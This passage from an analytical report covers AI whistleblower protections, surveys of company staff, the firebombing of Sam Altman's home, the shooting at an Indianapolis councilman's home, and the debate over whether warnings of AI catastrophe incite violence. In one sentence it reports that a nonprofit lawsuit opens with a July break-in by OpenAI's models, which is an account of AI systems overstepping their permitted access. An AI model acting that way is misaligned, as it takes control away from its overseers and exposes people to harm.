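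Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Any bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Transparency International U.S. (2025) backs Grassley's bill but opposes trading it for a federal ban on state AI laws. It argues that with fewer state laws, staff would have fewer violations to report and regulators would have less power to act on their reports.

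The EU rules are the broadest in that they can protect a person who goes to the press, though usually only if that person has tried official channels first or has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes whistleblower protections. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026.

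Money can also encourage reports. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a US Justice Department programme that pays informants a share of the assets the government seizes. It pays only for information about misconduct the department doesn't already know about, which gives staff a reason to go to the government before telling their employer. The programme offers nothing to an engineer worried about a legal but dangerous model.

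### Would staff report a concern?

AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies, and its appeal *Call on AI Companies* says many did not know, understand or trust the internal reporting systems. One said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Others expected reports to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. AIWI was campaigning for better policies at the time, so its choice of quotations may be selective. The companies describe their policies more favourably. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) asked whether their rules protected people who report in good faith without being certain, the answers it lists were all yes. Both accounts may be true, since a company can have a good policy that its staff do not know about.

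AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The questions cover their concerns, what stops them from speaking, and which channels they would use. AIWI advises staff to answer on a personal device and a private network. The survey page includes a promise to collect no metadata (technical details such as when and how someone answers), but also says that AIWI monitors metadata to detect false answers. This contradiction might deter nervous employees, so the staff with the most to fear may be the least likely to answer, as in the surveys of outside researchers.

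Since the new laws took effect, many staff have appeared willing to criticise the industry in public. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making AI that is far more capable than people act as intended. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, said that the most senior employees were the most worried.

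Few companies in any industry have staff who say such things openly and keep their jobs. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies have silenced criticism in general. But all three gave opinions about the industry, many of them already familiar, and many other signatories protect each of them. None of them published a secret document or reported a specific breach. These cases don't show whether someone would disclose a failure that the company wanted to hide, which is a harder test.

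People who object to a particular product may face more risk. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and her departure had nothing to do with her objections. She denies discriminating against anyone. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell which account is right, so those colleagues have to decide what to do about their own concerns without knowing.

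Reports to officials usually stay confidential, so staff may have made some that never reached the news. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports from AI company staff that his office has reviewed.

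## Violence against AI figures and the state of the AI risk debate

In April 2026 somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and four days later somebody firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Neither man is a critic of AI, but an attack meant to frighten people out of building or approving it is intimidation, just as an attack on its critics would be. The firebombing also put pressure on critics, because a White House adviser and others blamed it on people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe.

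### The firebombing and the prosecution

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), by an FBI agent, sets out the federal allegations against Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, he allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's two neighbouring houses, which set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Guards said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document in three parts.

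In the first part, "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that anyone who urged others to kill "must lead by example". He listed the names and addresses of apparent executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The next part discussed "our impending extinction". The last was a letter telling Altman that if he lived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. If he wrote it, he meant to threaten everyone on the list as well as Altman.

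San Francisco's district attorney charged the man accused of the Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home with trying to murder both Altman and a security guard (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He also faces two federal charges with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. Prosecutors will treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

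His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment in place of an ordinary prosecution. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, and that the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police had also been looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout.

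Two days after the firebombing, police responded to a report of gunfire in Altman's neighbourhood and arrested a man and a woman who had driven past a house there. Several news outlets described this as a second attack on Altman's home. When San Francisco police announced the arrests, they did not mention Altman or a motive, and they booked the pair for negligently firing a gun (SFPD, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, noted that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted him. On this evidence, the shooting should not count as violence over AI.

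### Shots at a councilman's home

On 1 April an Indianapolis planning commission approved a data centre for Metrobloks, according to Good Morning America (2026). The site is in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighbourhood whose councilman, Ron Gibson, supported the project against strong local opposition. On the morning of 6 April somebody fired 13 rounds at Gibson's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". CBS News reported that his child was at home. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" but had not identified a suspect, so the note was the evidence of motive.

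The neighbourhood group that opposed the data centre condemned the violence and said it would not let the shooting define its movement (Mirror Indy, 2026). Gibson told reporters that he still supported the project (Axios, *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting*, 2026). But he had already taken a public position, and a councillor elsewhere who had not could more easily vote no without ever mentioning the shooting.

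A fall in approvals would still not prove that the shooting had worked, because supporters of data centres also have to worry about voters. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a report that a town of 12,000 people near St Louis voted out every incumbent on its council after they had approved a data centre. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that by December opponents in Indianapolis were campaigning to unseat Gibson and other councillors. Most councillors are far more likely to lose an election than to be shot at, and voting them out is a legitimate way to oppose them.

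Few other cases have come to light. In the week after the firebombing, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported that the Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. At about the same time, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* reported no clear trend.

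### The dispute over blame

Altman initially linked the attack to a critical *New Yorker* profile of him, which he called "incendiary" in a blog post that day. The profile drew on conversations with more than 100 people, including Altman. He later called "incendiary" a bad choice of word after a tough day, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). The federal complaint describes writings about extinction and AI executives and does not mention the profile. Altman corrected himself quickly, but journalists now know that the subject of a profile may link it to violence. Altman also asked people on all sides to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

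On 12 April Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should take a serious look at what they had "helped incite". Doomer is a mocking name for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause a disaster. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, made a milder version of the point, asking the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Krishnan attached no penalty to his accusation, so under *NRA v. Vullo* it was ordinary political argument, like David Sacks's attack on Anthropic. But accusing campaigners of helping to incite an attempted murder is much graver than accusing a company of exaggerating risks to win favourable rules.

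PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, condemned the attack and wished Altman and his family safety and peace. It said that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and taken no other part in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote there that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

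Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, said that he had joined its online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When told firmly that it would, he stopped posting. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports both groups' accounts.

Both groups had an interest in making the contact look slight. But investigators could check their claims against the messages, and a PauseAI moderator who had begun deleting the suspect's posts while banning him stopped after realising they might be evidence. Even slight contact was enough to link PauseAI's name to the crime. The Decoder at first described the suspect as probably a "Pause AI follower". Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the suspect. She told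 Goldman that the group had been "really smeared".

### Do warnings of catastrophe incite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, made the case against the campaigners to Goldman, arguing that when well-known figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, young and anxious followers can become radicalised even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She gave the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She did not accuse Elmore of advocating violence.

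If someone believes that AI will soon kill everybody, that a handful of identifiable people are responsible, and that peaceful protest is failing, killing one of those people can look like self-defence. Warnings of extinction supply the first belief, and many also identify who is responsible. Moreno-Gama's essay "A Eulogy for Man", published online a few months before the attack, expresses all three beliefs. It says that "a few insecure men at the top" had made the choice for everyone, asks whether people should lie back and allow it, and praises a warrior who is willing to kill for his ideas.

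Another case supports Weiss-Blatt. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. He was still missing in April 2026. Because Kirchner helped lead the movement, his case is harder to dismiss than that of a stranger who posted 34 messages.

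Two cases can't show how much the warnings contributed. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have become violent anyway, and what he had read about AI may have determined only whom he attacked, though that would still have put Altman in danger. Fear of extinction seems a less likely motive for the Indianapolis shooting, because opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, noise and disruption. Psychiatric evidence at a trial could help show whether Moreno-Gama's violent ideas began before or after his interest in AI. Researchers could also compare attacks on AI executives with attacks on executives in other unpopular industries, where nobody predicts human extinction.

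It would be inconsistent to hold Elon Musk partly responsible for the abuse of Missy Cummings but automatically excuse the campaigners. By the same reasoning, people who warn of extinction should plainly tell their audience not to respond with violence. PauseAI and Stop AI did this before the attack and enforced it. A speaker who portrays named executives as murderers of humanity without also telling the audience not to respond with violence would deserve more of the blame.

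One reply to Weiss-Blatt is that sincere warnings of danger are an ordinary part of public life. Doctors warn about epidemics and engineers about unsafe bridges, even though a disturbed listener might attack a health minister or a builder. If a warning is true, withholding it could lead to far more deaths than it prevents. American law also protects such warnings. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), advocacy has counted as incitement only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed, and a prediction about AI falls far short of that standard. This reply justifies the warnings but not every way of phrasing them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology violently.

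Krishnan's critics also replied that AI companies' own leaders issue similar warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which four nonprofits filed in November 2026, collects many of them. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic accident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits selected quotations that suited their case, but the companies and their leaders made these statements in public.

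Such statements show that blaming only outsiders was selective, but not that warnings are harmless. If apocalyptic predictions radicalise people, Altman's could have done so too. Company leaders might answer that they also promise to manage the danger, which gives listeners less reason to despair. But in his essay, Moreno-Gama directs his anger at this combination, asking why anyone would "knowingly do this". A leader who says a product could kill everyone and keeps building it may provoke more rage than a campaigner who wants it stopped.

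Blaming peaceful critics may itself deter them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman that some members felt anxious and worried about becoming too associated with the attack. She thought nonviolent organising now mattered more because it gives people an alternative to violence. Her account shows that the dispute frightened some peaceful activists, but not that any of them left. They may have feared the police or their neighbours' opinion more than anything a White House adviser wrote.

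PauseAI adds that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful outlet. The two cases give this little support, because Moreno-Gama belonged to both groups' forums and Kirchner had co-founded one of the groups. But nobody can count the people whom a moderator or a peaceful march diverted from violence. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that recruits people to work on AI risks, took the most sensible position. He said that blaming the AI safety community was wrong, but that arguments about stakes this high can be misread as justifying extreme acts, so the community has to work continually to prevent radicalisation.

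### Has the debate narrowed?

Debate about the risks of AI has grown in volume. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the suit aims to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. The complaint opens with the July break-in by OpenAI's models and describes the defendants' systems as black boxes that the companies cannot control.

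The nonprofits' lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups whose documents OpenAI demanded in 2025. Little more than a year later, it was helping to sue the company. That is strong evidence that the subpoena did not silence this group. It is weaker evidence about the others, because this group litigates for a living and can answer a legal demand more cheaply than a lone campaigner. The nonprofits also have experienced lawyers. The first listed on the complaint is Matthew Platkin, who as New Jersey's attorney general sent the subpoena that First Choice Women's Resource Centers challenged.

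Prominent researchers also speak freely, including some who still work at the companies they criticise, such as Evan Hubinger. PauseAI's American branch went ahead with its work in Washington during the week of the firebombing.

The most prominent critics are a poor test of whether threats silence people, however, because under Schauer's theory threats would be least likely to deter a famous scientist, a law group or an employee whom a rival would readily hire. The total number of public statements can also rise while some critics stop speaking. In an invented example, 200 critics with secure jobs or lawyers each make five public statements about AI in a year, and 100 critics without such protection each make two. A year later, daily news coverage has doubled the number of protected critics, while half of the unprotected ones have withdrawn. If critics in each group still speak at the same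 rate, the total rises from 1,200 statements to 2,100.

| Invented case | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by protected critics | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Statements by unprotected critics | 200 | 100 |
| All statements | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Share from unprotected critics | 17% | 5% |

Anyone who counted statements would find that debate had grown by 75 percent. News coverage could hide the loss completely, because reporters tend to call people who have spoken before.

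The evidence that unprotected critics of AI have withdrawn is indirect. The best evidence about foreign critics is the testimony in the visa case, but those witnesses were reacting to a policy on content moderation, not AI safety. A foreign researcher who urges AI companies to block harmful answers might reasonably wonder whether officials would distinguish that from content moderation.

Some professors kept students and other junior researchers off subjects likely to attract harassment, according to interviews that predate ChatGPT. The best evidence about uninsured critics concerns AI directly. Insurers refused to cover Tyler Johnston, but he kept criticising OpenAI, so the refusal would suggest that critics are withdrawing from the debate only if other small groups stopped for the same reason.

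Some narrowing may also be deliberate. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views. Excluding people who favour violence is benign deterrence in Schauer's sense. Tight control could also remove blunt but peaceful statements, and cautious organisers have had more reason to remove them since April.

The missing voices matter because people in different positions know different things. A well-known scientist can explain why powerful AI might be dangerous, and thousands of others can repeat the argument. But a doctoral student on a visa who spends months testing a chatbot may be the only outsider who knows that it gives a particular kind of dangerous advice. If she drops the project, the debate loses that information, and another open letter about extinction will not supply it. A resident who has studied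 a data centre's effect on electricity bills may stay away from a hearing because she fears that people will link her to the shooting at Gibson's home, and her local knowledge is just as hard to replace.

Campaign groups could test part of this with records they already hold. PauseAI could use its server records to count how many members who posted regularly before 10 April 2026 stopped posting, left or switched to a pseudonym in the following three months, and compare them with members of a similar group that the news coverage did not mention. It would need to exclude new members, because publicity attracts newcomers, whose arrival would hide the departures. If it also asked those who left about their age, their immigration status and whether an employer or lawyer would defend them, it could learn whether the people who went quiet were the ones with the least protection.
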